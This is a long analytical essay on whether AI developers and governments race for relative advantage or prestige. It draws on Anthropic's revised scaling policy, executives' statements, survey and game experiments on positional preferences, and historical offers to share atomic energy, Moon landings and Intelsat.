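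Sceptics rightly point out that Amodei's arguments suit a company that sells AI in America and competes with Chinese developers. But his essays are mostly about which countries should lead, and his coalition would still have its lead if OpenAI or Google finished first. The essays therefore can't show whether he needs Anthropic to win.

Anthropic has made some real sacrifices. It had a version of its chatbot, Claude, ready in the summer of 2022 but held it back, according to Amodei partly to avoid starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and became widely known. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to give the American military unrestricted use of its models. The government labelled it a supply-chain risk and ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, and OpenAI signed a deal with the Department of War. Both decisions are hard to explain by a desire for short-term profit or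 a determination to be first regardless of the consequences. What followed also gave Anthropic reason to think that when it holds back, a competitor takes the opportunity.

### The pause that Anthropic withdrew

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models if it could not make them safe enough, whatever its competitors did. It dropped this commitment in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July, explains the change by arguing that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong precautions, the least careful developers would set the pace and the responsible one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this has not happened yet but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

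Anthropic (2026) said it also made the change because tests had turned out to be too ambiguous to show when a model had crossed a danger line, governments had moved slowly, and one company might be unable to achieve the strictest safeguards alone. Semafor reported that an Anthropic executive told *TIME* it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Whether this is a good argument depends largely on how rivals would respond. Suppose three developers are equally likely to finish first. The careful one's AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and each of the others' has a 20% chance, so the overall risk is about 17%. If the careful developer drops out and the others carry on as before, the risk rises to 20%, so it should have stayed. But if the other two feel less hurried and their risk falls to 15%, everyone is safer without it. In Armstrong and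 colleagues' race model, adding competitors makes a disaster more likely. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a similar vicious cycle, in which looser commitments speed up development, which gives companies a reason to loosen them further.

Anthropic kept some of its commitments. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the company lowered none of its existing safeguards and promised to match competitors' measures where these are more effective and cost about the same. Anthropic also says it will follow its stricter recommendations for the whole industry when it is confident that the other relevant developers are doing so. A company that wanted safety but feared being the only one to hold back would behave this way. That explanation would look much weaker if Anthropic declined to join a credible agreement among developers.

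According to *TIME*, Anthropic also promised to delay development if its leaders judged that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. OpenAI's promise to assist a rival applies when OpenAI is clearly behind, so neither company has to act if the two are level, as they roughly have been in 2026.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, said Anthropic was dropping the "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself. Fortune (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, who had done research at Anthropic and OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and said the two companies cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety. Anthropic answered that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* notes that the company also pointed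 to its scaling policy, which sets out when to slow down. That answer was weaker than it would have been a year earlier, because under the new policy slowing down depends partly on what competitors do.

A developer can consistently warn that a technology is dangerous and race to build it, if it believes that someone will build the technology anyway and wants to be the one who does. But the argument "better us than someone careless" doesn't specify when a company should stop. Any developer that trusts its own judgement can use the argument at any level of danger, and so can one that wants to win and uses the argument to make that sound respectable.

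### Meta, Google DeepMind, xAI and DeepSeek

In his August 2026 essay, *The future is for everyone*, Mark Zuckerberg promises wide access and supports a national lead. Rendall and colleagues quote him on the importance of actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Slowing rivals is about relative position, since it adds nothing to what Meta can build. But the position at stake is America's, and Meta, as a company regulated in Washington, has good reasons to express concern for it publicly.

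For some years Meta shared more than any other large American developer by publishing the weights of its Llama models. Zuckerberg explained in 2024 that selling access to models wasn't Meta's business and that he didn't want to depend on a competitor's platform. Publishing the weights therefore cost Meta little revenue and put pressure on companies that did sell access. In 2025 he said that Meta would have to be careful about what it published as it approached superintelligence, which made it less certain that Meta would share its most valuable models. That September he said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that being too late was the bigger risk. Zuckerberg controls a majority of Meta's shareholder votes, so he can spend on that scale even if other investors object. He is also freer than most chief executives to pursue prestige, though that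 isn't evidence that he does.

Google DeepMind's Hassabis has taken a position close to Anthropic's. Semafor reports that the chief executives of both companies suggested in early 2026 that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators. In an interview at Davos that January, Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if every other company and country joined it. Such a conditional offer to slow down is easy to make while nobody expects the condition to be met, though it would be embarrassing to withdraw if that happened.

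Musk's conduct since leaving OpenAI is the hardest to explain by a fear of concentrated power alone. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4, and set up xAI the same month. A pause would have helped a new company catch up, but he may also have sincerely wanted one and started xAI because he doubted it would happen. In 2025 he said he had dragged his feet on AI until he realised it would happen with or without him, and that he would rather be a participant than a spectator. This is an unusually frank statement of a motive that most accounts of AI races omit. Someone who hates being left out might accept a prominent role in a joint project.

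Among Chinese developers, Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has made the clearest statement about prestige. In a 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr, he said that China couldn't remain a follower forever and had to start contributing original ideas. He described publishing models openly as more a cultural act than a commercial one, and said that giving brings extra honour and that engineers feel proud when others follow their work. Liang wants a kind of prestige that grows when he gives his results away. But openness also helps a company that is behind attract customers and recruits, so DeepSeek's behaviour would be more informative if it had a model that was clearly the best in the world.

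### Who founds AI companies, and who pays for them

Several leading developers exist because someone didn't trust an earlier one. OpenAI's founders feared Google, Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, and Musk started xAI after losing an argument over control of OpenAI. Sutskever, who had voted to fire Altman, founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024. Each of these founders could describe their company as a safer choice or a counterbalance, but it was also another competitor. People who were content to let another careful developer win had less reason to start a company, so we hear less from them.

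Resignations bias the record further, because employees who think their company is too keen to win are more likely to leave, and the colleagues who remain are more comfortable with the race. Coxon had seen both companies from the inside, but people angry enough to resign in public tend to take the worst view of what they saw. Neither group is a fair sample, though those who left have at least given up something by speaking.

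Raising money gives AI developers a reason to say that being first matters. In a pitch to investors that TechCrunch described in April 2023, Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up later. By late 2026 several developers were still close together at the front, so the prediction seems to have been wrong. But it gave investors a reason to commit a very large sum at once. A founder who said that second place would be fine, or that the company would stop and help a safer rival, would find the same money harder to raise.

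Investors also make the leaders' private motives harder to see, because a chief executive who wants glory can describe every expensive step towards it as a way to win the market. A developer's behaviour will distinguish the desire for glory from the desire for profit only when being first is no longer profitable. If the developer then kept racing at a loss despite a fair offer for its business, there would be few explanations other than fear, conviction or pride.

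## Experiments and surveys on relative gains

When governments and AI companies act to get more AI, they usually improve their rank too, so their conduct seldom shows which of the two they wanted. Researchers can separate the two by offering people a gain without a higher rank, or a higher rank without a gain. They have done this with salaries, trade deals and small sums of money, but they have rarely studied the kind of people who would decide what to do with an advanced AI.

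### Having more, or more than others

In 1998 Sara Solnick and David Hemenway published a survey of 257 students, faculty and staff at the Harvard School of Public Health. One question described two imaginary worlds. In the first, the respondent earned $50,000 a year and other people earned $25,000. In the second, the respondent earned $100,000 and others earned $200,000. About half preferred the first world, even though prices were the same in both and they could buy twice as much in the second.

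The answers depended heavily on the good. *Mea Culpa*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, quotes the main results. In the 1998 survey, people cared most about rank in physical attractiveness and intelligence, and least about rank in holiday time. In a second survey, published by Solnick and Hemenway in 2005, people chose rank more often for public goods, such as neighbourhood playgrounds, than for private ones, and seldom chose it for health and safety. Grolleau and Saïd repeated the exercise in France, with mostly similar results, in *Do You Prefer Having More or More than Others?* (2008).

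These results fit the idea that a principal could care a lot about who has the best AI model and little about who has the best hospitals, although a neighbourhood playground is very different from a national AI programme.

Respondents to these questions could choose to be ahead or behind but not level, so their answers don't show how much they would value a tie, which matters for sharing. A third world in which everybody earned $75,000 would have helped.

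The University of Vermont summed up Solnick's later research by saying that Americans want to be "just ahead of the Joneses". This suggests that they want a lead, but not necessarily a large one. If so, a contest for total control would risk far more than getting that lead requires.

The choices were hypothetical, as in Frank's questions about houses and holidays. Some respondents may also have thought that a high relative income would get them a better house or a better choice of schools, even with prices fixed. The surveys are therefore only weak evidence of how much people would really give up for rank.

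### Trade deals that also help the other country

Political scientists have asked similar questions about countries. Rousseau (2002), in *Motivations for Choice*, found that the importance people attach to relative gains varies with their own beliefs, the nature of the opponent and the situation. Fear of what a rival might do with its gains could explain the effect of the opponent, but so could pride. Football supporters, for example, hate losing to their local rivals more than to anyone else, even though those rivals pose no physical threat.

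Mutz and Kim (2017), in *The Impact of In-group Favoritism on Trade Preferences*, tested more directly whether Americans mind another country's gain. They described a trade policy to 2,350 people from a nationally representative panel. Some read that the United States would gain jobs and its trading partner would lose them, some that both countries would gain jobs, and the rest that the United States would lose jobs and its partner would gain them. Respondents rated their support for the policy on a four-point scale.

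People cared a great deal about American jobs. Support was 69% higher when the United States gained than when it lost, and only 22% favoured a policy that would cost one American job and create 1,000 jobs abroad. But as long as Americans gained, average support was about the same whether the trading partner gained or lost. The two groups averaged 2.78 and 2.74, a difference that chance could easily explain. If the average American had wanted a bigger lead over the trading partner, support should have been clearly higher when the partner lost.

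However, the average combines people with opposite preferences. Two to three months earlier, Mutz and Kim had measured the respondents' social dominance orientation, which is how much someone prefers hierarchy between groups to equality. Respondents above the median liked the policy more when the other country lost jobs, while those below it liked the policy more when both countries gained. The half of the sample who thought that trade helps one country at the other's expense also preferred the other country to lose. The two attitudes were almost uncorrelated, so these were not the same group of people.

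A large minority of Americans appear to have a positional preference about trade, but some who seemed to want a wider gap may simply have thought they were choosing more American jobs. The stated American gain was the same whether the partner gained or lost, but when Mutz and Kim checked, respondents thought the United States gained more if the partner lost.

Grievance could also explain some of the answers. Before the experiment, half the sample said that trade helped other countries and hurt the United States, and under 1% said the reverse. People who think their country has been losing for years may want to make up for those losses rather than gain an advantage over other countries.

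The experiment also let people favour a relative advantage without sacrificing any American jobs, because the American gain was the same either way. Mutz and Kim retell an Eastern European folk tale about a man who does make a sacrifice. God offers a peasant called Vladimir anything he wants, on condition that his neighbour gets twice as much, and Vladimir asks God to take out one of his eyes. To learn how strongly people wanted the other country to lose, the experimenters would have had to offer a choice between, say, 1,000 American jobs with a loss abroad and 1,500 with a gain abroad.

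Leaders may not resemble the average respondent. Mutz and Kim found that zero-sum views of trade were more common among older, well-educated, well-paid people, as most senior officials and executives are. Poorly educated men, who seldom get those jobs, scored higher on social dominance.

### Fairness and falling behind

People may also object to a rival's gain because they think the deal is unfair. In a national survey experiment on trade, Ryan Brutger and Brian Rathbun (2021) studied two ideas of fairness, equality (both countries gain the same amount) and equity (each country gains in proportion to what it contributes).

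Political Science Now's *Fairness According to Whom?* describes research that finds an "asymmetric" sense of fairness, in which people worry about their country "falling behind" others. This resembles the defensive positionalism that Grieco attributed to states. Both are compatible with sharing an AI equally.

The same article argues that Black Americans worry less than white Americans about falling behind other countries and care more about equal treatment, because they have not had the same privileges at home. ProMarket's *How Race Shapes Americans’ Views of Fairness and Trade* (2026) describes a test of this idea using the answers of 2,674 white and Black respondents to Brutger and Rathbun's experiment. If the argument is right, it counts against the view that fear of foreign attack fully explains concern for national rank, since an attack on the country would harm both groups.

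A concern for equity can look like a wish to lead. *What's Fair in International Politics?* (2020) reports that people who care about equality tend to support policies that benefit both sides, while those who care about equity tend to support policies that maximise relative gains, even after controlling for party and ideology. An American who cares about equity and believes the United States did 70% of the work on AI might reject half of a shared AI as unfair but be satisfied with 70%. Someone who wanted to dominate for its own sake would not be satisfied just because the country's share matched its contribution.

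### Officials on an island

In *Losing Face and Sinking Costs*, Jonathan Renshon (2015) reports one of the few experiments on status with people who hold real power. Renshon recruited 77 participants from a Harvard programme for senior government employees and military officers, and 64 Boston-area adults of similar age and background. Some of the officers were candidates for promotion to general or admiral.

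Participants first spent several minutes writing about work. Renshon randomly assigned a third of them to imagine losing status among their colleagues, a third to imagine gaining it, and the rest to describe a typical day. They then played the Island Game, in which each player began with half an island and 100 soldiers worth 10 cents each. Every turn, a player could stop and keep the value of the remaining soldiers, or send up to 15 of them to fight for more territory. Capturing the whole island paid $200. Renshon had rigged the game so that players lost territory every turn, and nobody won.

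Players chose between keeping up to $10 and spending it on a contest for $200 with unknown odds. Half the island was worth nothing in itself, so they were not choosing between a sure half and a chance at the whole. A player willing to spend all $10 needed at least a 5% chance of winning to break even. The game therefore measures how long people persist in a losing fight, which resembles a race more than a lottery.

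Imagining a loss of status made people feel lower in status and value status more, but it did not significantly increase the amount they spent in the game. After imagining the loss, less powerful people spent more than average and more powerful people spent less. Renshon found this whether he measured power by job, by the number of people they had managed or by how powerful they felt. In the group that wrote about a typical day, power made no difference to spending.

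Renshon's claim that this is strong evidence that fear of losing status harms decisions goes too far for the sample as a whole, because the overall effect could have been due to chance and each group included only about 26 officials. The clearest results also came from the finer measures of power, while the simple comparison between officials and everyone else was less certain. A chapter of the same title in Renshon's book adds an experiment about a hypothetical investment.

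If the difference holds up, leaders of strong governments and companies should be less easily provoked by a threat to their rank. Renshon warns against concluding that leaders are immune to such threats, since a president who thinks the country is in decline may feel weak despite commanding an army. On this view, the government that believes it is losing the AI race would be the most likely to keep spending heavily on it. But the participants imagined losing their own standing at work, and a threat to a country's rank may not feel the same.

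### What people say about AI

In the spring of 2025, Gallup asked American adults to choose between safety rules and faster AI development. It found that 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly, and 9% wanted it to develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. The question didn't mention other countries, so people could choose safety without imagining that China would get ahead as a result. The survey therefore doesn't show how they would choose between safety and the United States being first.

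Researchers have also asked about limits on AI without naming a rival. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) measured agreement, on a scale from 1 to 7, with statements including "I support government regulation that slows down AI development" and one supporting "a global ban on data centers" large enough to train AI systems smarter than humans. Government regulation could leave a country behind, whereas a global ban would stop everyone, so a person who supported the ban but opposed the regulation might be worried about rivals. But the ban is also much more drastic, so a difference between the two answers could just reflect how strict people want the limits to be.

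Sharing an AI would require a country to give up some sovereignty, and the wording in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes closer to describing that sacrifice. Respondents said how far they agreed that their country should work with others to solve global problems, "even if this reduces" its "national sovereignty". But the question is about global problems in general, and a refusal to give up sovereignty, like Trump's rejection of "globalist" control, doesn't necessarily come from a wish to lead.

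*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China and the United States, about six military uses of AI. People who thought AI was beneficial were more willing to support these uses. Unexpectedly, so were people who thought AI was risky. One possible reason is that people who take AI's dangers seriously want their own army to have it before another country's does. The survey can't confirm this because it found only an association, and people who see AI as risky may differ from others in many ways.

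A better poll would propose the same slowdown to everyone and vary only what the rival does. Pollsters could ask three groups of Americans whether they would support slowing AI development for safety. They would tell the first group nothing about China, the second that China would carry on, and the third that China would slow down equally and inspectors would confirm it. If support fell in the second group and recovered in the third, that would show people worry about China gaining on them, but not whether the worry comes from fear or pride.

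A fourth group could consider an agreement that let China catch up and then held both countries level, with reliable inspections and protection against attack. People who supported the equal slowdown but rejected this agreement would show that they wanted to keep the lead. Pollsters could ask people in China the same questions with the countries reversed, but the catch-up agreement would mean something different there because China would not be giving up a lead. Even clear answers would mainly be evidence of what a government could persuade its voters to accept, and a president might care much more about winning than voters do.

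### Playing out the race

Intelligence Rising is a tabletop simulation game in which teams play governments, such as those of the United States and China, and technology companies that are trying to build AI able to transform society. Players live with the consequences of their choices for a few hours. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what the game's three lead facilitators learned from 43 games between 2020 and 2024, totaling almost 200 hours.

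International agreements came up repeatedly, and players could cooperate, but it was hard and usually happened only when a government imposed it, for example by taking over its country's AI companies or partnering with them. Even after teams agreed to slow down and focus on safety, they struggled to trust each other, and deception was common. Companies generally raced, and they emphasised safety to governments while often giving it a low priority internally.

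In the games, races often ended with an American bloc facing a Chinese one, and the losing side using military force to stop the winning side from deploying its AI. The losing side may have feared what the winner would do, or refused to come second. The facilitators' conclusions fit fear better. They came to think that agreements protecting the autonomy of both democratic and non-democratic governments were often necessary for the best outcomes, and became more willing to accept China "winning" if such an agreement protected Western states. This matches a principal that insists on a minimum of safety but doesn't need to come first. However, these are the views of people who watched the games, and they don't establish that the players stopped competing once they had such protection.

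Being first also need not pay off as people expect. In the games, several teams often reached transformative AI at the same time, so there was no single winner. How often that happens depends on a game's rules and is at most a weak guide to the real technology.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues rely on the facilitators' memories, which an independent interviewer collected in a structured way, rather than on a count of players' choices. The players also knew they had come to play a game about an AI race, which encourages racing. They may also be poor stand-ins for the leaders they play. Renshon cites earlier work in which students asked to act as leaders acted more like themselves. American players of Intelligence Rising had trouble switching from playing a president of one party to playing one from the other, so they may have had at least as much trouble imagining what a Chinese leader wants.

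Games have an advantage over real negotiations because facilitators can enforce any promise. In a randomly chosen half of the games, they could guarantee every team its independence and a fixed share of the benefits, whatever happened. If teams with this guarantee raced as hard as the others, fear would be a poor explanation for racing. Facilitators would need to record choices as players made them and run enough games that one aggressive player couldn't decide the overall result.

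### The missing experiment

None of these studies gives people with power a choice between a guaranteed share and a fair lottery for everything while keeping them safe either way. The Island Game could be turned into such a test with a few changes. Half the island would pay $100, the whole island would pay $200, and a fair coin would replace the fighting. Officials and executives would then face one of four versions, at random:

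| Version | The choice | What it adds to the version above |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | $100 for certain, or a coin toss for $200 or nothing | – |
| Anonymous partner | $100 each, or a coin toss for the whole $200 | Another person's gain or loss |
| Known rival | The same, with the result announced to colleagues | Public rank |
| Known rival with power | The same, but the winner of a toss can also take money the loser earned earlier | Danger |

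In the versions with two people, the toss would happen only if both chose it, so nobody would have a reason to hide their preference. The first version measures willingness to take risks. If 20% chose the toss when alone and 35% chose it against a known rival, the extra 15 percentage points would suggest concern for rank. That figure might understate the concern, because some people would refuse the toss out of sympathy for the loser. The last version should make people more cautious, since losing would be worse and the even split would remain safe.

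A difference of that size would be easy to miss. Researchers would need about 140 people in each version for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual level of statistical significance, and Renshon had 77 officials in total. Researchers would also want to offer a split of $110 to $90, with a coin toss deciding who got the larger share. Anyone who preferred that to both an even split and the all-or-nothing toss would be like Solnick's respondents, who wanted to be just ahead.

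The same people could then choose for their country between half of a shared AI, with safeguards that were certain to hold, and a fair lottery for full control. The researchers would have to ask afterwards whether participants had believed the safeguards would hold. Mutz and Kim's respondents doubted a much simpler statement about jobs, and officials who have spent their careers worrying about broken treaties may be unable to set that worry aside when answering a questionnaire.

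Real money gives participants a reason to answer carefully, but $200 is a poor substitute for control of AI. Renshon argues that adding moderate stakes changes behaviour more than raising existing ones. But in the Chinese lottery experiment by Chark and colleagues, very large prizes made people more cautious. Officials who gambled over an island might therefore still accept half if their country's future depended on it. Students would be an even less certain guide to such decisions. In an experiment by Fehr and List that Renshon cites, chief executives were more trusting and more trustworthy than students, so experiments on students, the usual laboratory subjects, might make a sharing agreement look harder to reach than it is.

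## Past offers to share a strategic technology

A few governments have had to choose between sharing a powerful technology and trying to control it alone. In 1946 the United States offered to put atomic energy under international control. President Kennedy twice proposed that Americans and Soviets go to the Moon together. In 1964 the United States took on partners in a worldwide satellite system. The value of the responses as evidence depends on whether each offer was sincere and whether the other side believed it.

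### Atomic energy in 1946

At the start of 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs. Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, a former head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, led work on how to control the technology. Their consultants, led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, doubted that inspections alone would be enough. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report, finished in March, therefore proposed giving all the dangerous work to a new United Nations body, the Atomic Development Authority. It would own the raw materials for bombs and run the mines, refineries and plants, while countries would run their own power stations under licence.

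*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how the Authority would have spread its plants across many countries, so that no country would have a great advantage if the arrangement collapsed. Once fully carried out, the plan would have come close to splitting a jointly controlled technology evenly.

The United States would have reached that position slowly. Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* says in its chapter on the transition that enough plants would stay on American soil throughout. If the plan broke down, "we shall be in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons". The report also says that the American monopoly would not last anyway, and cites a general view that the situation would change profoundly within five to twenty years. If the transfer had taken five years, the United States would have given up at most about fifteen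 years of monopoly and perhaps none. A government that valued being first might still trade away a lead it expected to lose, so the offer is only moderate evidence that Washington was content to be level with other states.

Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American proposal to the United Nations that June, made it tougher. Oppenheimer's group had relied on openness and cooperation more than on punishment, as Los Alamos National Laboratory explains in an account that draws on the historian Alex Wellerstein. Baruch wanted swift and certain punishment for cheating, and no veto in the Security Council to prevent it. A few days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, presented a very different plan:

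| | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|
| First steps | The Soviet Union opens its resources to a survey, while the United States keeps its bombs | The United States destroys its bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| Final position | No country has bombs, and an international authority manages the dangerous work | No country may make or use bombs, and a UN committee monitors compliance |
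| Punishment for cheating | International, with no veto | Under each country's own laws, with the veto kept |

Each government asked the other to make the first concession. Zaidi and Dafoe describe a "hidden U.S. veto" in Baruch's version, because the Americans could have learned a great deal about Soviet resources and then abandoned the process without losing much. Under Gromyko's version, the United States would instead have disarmed before anyone could be sure that others were not building bombs. In December 1946 ten members of the UN commission voted for the American plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in practice ended it. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

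### Whether distrust was enough

Distrust can explain both refusals. Suppose the Soviet government wanted only to avoid an American monopoly, and thought its own bomb project was 90% likely to end that monopoly within a few years. Accepting Baruch's plan would have been safer only if the Americans were more than 90% likely to carry it out in full, and Stalin had no reason to be so confident. An American government that wanted only safety had just as good a reason to reject Gromyko's plan, which would have required it to give up its monopoly in return for a promise.

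The checks would also have been weaker than the planners believed. The Authority was supposed to supply power stations with "denatured" fuel that nobody could turn into a bomb, but Zaidi and Dafoe note that such fuel is not technically possible. A government that accepted the plan because it trusted denatured fuel would have taken a larger risk than it knew.

Other explanations for the failure don't require a wish for supremacy either. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of later writing, lists Cold War tensions, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic politics. It takes these mainly from Zaidi and Dafoe, so it adds little independent support. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that any one of several causes would have been enough. If they are right, the talks would have failed whether or not either government cared about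 rank, so we can't infer from the failure whether they did.

Some of the evidence suggests that American officials valued being ahead for its own sake. Baruch's changes protected the American lead for longer than Oppenheimer's group had thought necessary, and by the middle of 1946 the Truman administration had given up hope of agreement and was negotiating for propaganda. The historian Shane Maddock thinks Baruch may have designed his plan as propaganda from the start. But James Byrnes, the secretary of state, came to support international control in late 1945 after finding that the bomb wasn't helping him in negotiations with the Soviets, which suggests he valued the lead for what it could get him.

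Much less is known about what the Soviet leadership wanted. According to a second-hand account repeated by the historian David Holloway, Stalin said after Hiroshima that the balance had been destroyed. He could have said this because he feared attack or because he thought a great power had to have whatever its rival had, and either would have been a reason to want his own bomb.

The refusals of 1946 are weaker evidence than they appear, because neither side had good reason to trust the other's offer, and by the summer neither expected its own to succeed. Historians think the Soviet government proposed the Gromyko Plan for its propaganda value, and perhaps to learn more about the American programme.

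### "Like being second any time"

The Moon race is a better test of whether a government valued rank apart from security, because a landing had little military use. On 21 November 1962 Kennedy met James Webb, the head of NASA, to discuss spending about $440 million more on Apollo, the Moon landing programme. The money might have moved the planned landing from October to May 1967, though Webb doubted it would save much time.

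In a meeting Kennedy taped, transcribed in *Transcript of Presidential Meeting in the Cabinet Room of the White House*, prepared by Dwayne Day, he told Webb that getting to the Moon second would be nice, "but it's like being second any time". Webb wanted a wider programme that would make the United States preeminent in space. Kennedy answered that Americans had been claiming preeminence for five years and nobody believed it, because the Soviets had the bigger rocket and had launched the first satellite. He said the only justification for spending so much so fast was the hope of starting behind the Soviets and passing them. Because he was "not that interested in space", he would otherwise have spread the money over a longer period.

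Winning may not have been Kennedy's only concern. Shortly before that remark on the tape, he gave two reasons for putting so much money into space. The first was its "defense implications", and the second was that the Soviet Union had made space "a test of the system".

The military reason for the landing itself was probably the weaker one. Barnhart (2022), in *Emerging Technologies, Prestige Motivations and the Dynamics of International Competition*, points out that the Saturn rocket was no use as a missile. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, had told Kennedy in 1961 that major achievements in space brought prestige even when their military value was marginal. According to JFK Library (2011), Kennedy told Webb in September 1963 that they had to find "a military use for what we're doing" in space or it would look like a stunt. That he still needed to find one suggests defence had not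 been the main purpose.

Barnhart's account of prestige helps explain why Webb's alternative didn't appeal to Kennedy. She defines prestige by what people believe other people believe, so a feat brings prestige only if it is rare, conspicuous and easy for non-experts to understand. Kennedy thought the United States already led in space science, which might have satisfied someone who wanted to be ahead whether or not anybody noticed. Kennedy complained that the country had the world's leading particle accelerator and nobody, himself included, knew anything about it. He also said he would have pursued a spectacular achievement on Earth instead, such as desalting the ocean, if it had been as convincing as space.

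He may have wanted the world's admiration for its practical benefits. In 1960 polls that Barnhart cites, 59% of French respondents expected the Soviet Union to lead the world in science by 1970, and only 18% expected the United States to. American politicians feared that countries would line up behind whichever superpower looked like the leader. Musgrave and Nexon (2018), in *Defending Hierarchy from the Moon to the Indian Ocean*, argue that leading powers pay for spectacular projects when they fear that others will stop accepting their leadership. They compare Apollo with the huge fleets that a Ming emperor sent around the Indian Ocean in the early fifteenth century, after seizing the throne from his nephew. In both cases the spending stopped once the doubts about the leader had passed.

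Musgrave and Nexon also consider whether contractors and politicians pushed for Apollo because of the money. They found that members of Congress worried about the cost, and that when Kennedy demanded to know who would object to making the Moon the top priority, Webb could name only "the brainy people in industry and in the universities". This is good evidence against the financial explanation. It is harder to tell whether Kennedy wanted prestige to keep allies or because he enjoyed it, and Musgrave and Nexon admit that their way of weighing evidence is subjective and somewhat crude. Barnhart thinks both motives mattered, since American officials worried about the country's self-confidence as well as its influence abroad.

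### The offer to go together

Kennedy's offers to share the moon trip with the Soviet Union are a further test of whether he cared only about being first, because a joint landing would have been a tie. If he had placed no value on a tie, we would expect him never to have proposed one.

Kennedy first made the offer in June 1961, at his Vienna summit with the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, ten days after announcing the Moon landing as a national goal. Khrushchev wasn't interested. NASA's *A Historic Meeting on Spaceflight* describes Kennedy as quietly looking for ways to back out of his Moon landing commitment. He made the offer in private, so he can't have made it mainly to look generous. But the Soviet Union was ahead at the time, so a tie would have been an improvement for the United States.

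By September 1963 the American Moon program had better prospects and a higher cost. On 18 September Kennedy told NASA administrator James Webb that putting a man on the Moon "really is a stunt" and wasn't worth so many billions (History News Network, 2011). Two days later he proposed a joint expedition with the Soviet Union to the UN General Assembly, asking why the first flight to the Moon should be "a matter of national competition" (JFK Library, *Address Before the 18th General Assembly of the United Nations*, 1963).

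The timing suggests that Kennedy wanted to be first, but not above all else. Suppose he thought the United States had a 60% chance of winning, and that sharing the work would save money worth a fifth as much to him as a win. Offering a joint landing would then make sense if he valued the tie itself at more than 40% of a win. These numbers are invented, but any plausible ones also imply that a joint landing was worth a good deal to him. Or he may have expected a refusal and wanted the credit for asking. He could have had both aims, since an offer the Soviets rejected would still have made the United States look peaceful.

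The first Soviet reaction was warm. Smith (1963), in *Russ praise president's U.N. speech*, reported that the Soviet delegates seemed delighted and that Foreign Minister Gromyko called the speech "very good". Khrushchev was cooler, and in October he said that the Soviet Union had no plans at present to send people to the Moon. His son Sergei claimed decades later that Khrushchev had turned down the 1961 offer because close cooperation would have revealed how few long-range missiles the Soviets had, and that he was reconsidering in the autumn of 1963. Nobody can check this recollection. If it is true, the Soviets refused the 1961 offer out of fear, even though they were ahead in space.

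Kennedy also faced opposition in Congress, which that autumn barred NASA from spending money on a joint landing with another country without its consent. Some members did not want to share the triumph, and others feared giving away rocket technology. After Kennedy's death in November, the proposal soon faded.

The Soviet Union committed to a Moon landing only in 1964. When Kennedy told Webb in late 1962 that they were in a race, there was no solid evidence of a Soviet lunar programme, and the Soviets didn't think the Americans were serious about theirs. Some people now suspect that the United States is likewise racing China to superintelligence before China has entered the race.

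In July 1975, six years after the first Moon landing, an American and a Soviet spacecraft docked in orbit. Engineers had designed a docking mechanism with matching halves so that either craft could take the active role. The article *Howdy Partner!* describes the mission as an attempt to advertise better relations between the superpowers, and says critics then used the mission to attack those relations. By 1975, neither country could lose the Moon race by cooperating. A party that wants to be first may be much more willing to share once the contest is over, although better relations could also explain why the two countries cooperated.

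### Intelsat

In the early 1960s the United States was the only Western country that could launch a communications satellite into a high orbit. It could have built a worldwide system alone and sold access to it, but it invited other countries to become part-owners. In August 1964 eleven countries, including the United States, signed the agreements that created Intelsat. The system's first satellite, Early Bird, began carrying calls and television across the Atlantic in 1965.

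Each partner's ownership share depended on how much international telephone traffic it expected to have. Comsat, a private company that Congress had created to represent the United States, began with 61%. Western European countries together had 30.5%, and Canada, Australia and Japan had the remaining 8.5%. Newcomers could take up to 17%, which would shrink the existing partners' shares in proportion, so Comsat's share could not fall below about 50.6%. Comsat also managed the system.

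Votes were proportional to ownership, and important decisions needed the votes of Comsat, the largest owner, plus another 12.5 percentage points. Comsat could therefore block any important decision but couldn't pass one alone. Even with all the votes of Canada, Australia and Japan, it would have been four points short, so the Europeans could hold up an important American proposal if they voted together.

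The partners accepted American control partly because it was temporary. The 1964 agreements called for a conference to negotiate permanent terms, which took effect in 1973. These terms based each member's ownership share on its use of the system and capped any member's share of the board's votes at 40%. A decision could pass with two-thirds of the votes, from at least four board members, or with the support of all but three board members, regardless of how many votes they held. Even with 40% of the votes, the United States could defeat a proposal only if at least three other board members joined it. Comsat also gave up managing the system during the 1970s, and by the 1980s the American share had fallen to roughly a quarter, still the largest.

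The United States went from a majority and a veto to a large minority share in under ten years, without leaving. That change would not have mattered to a government that wanted to be first and didn't mind by how much, but one that cared only about dominance would have resisted much harder.

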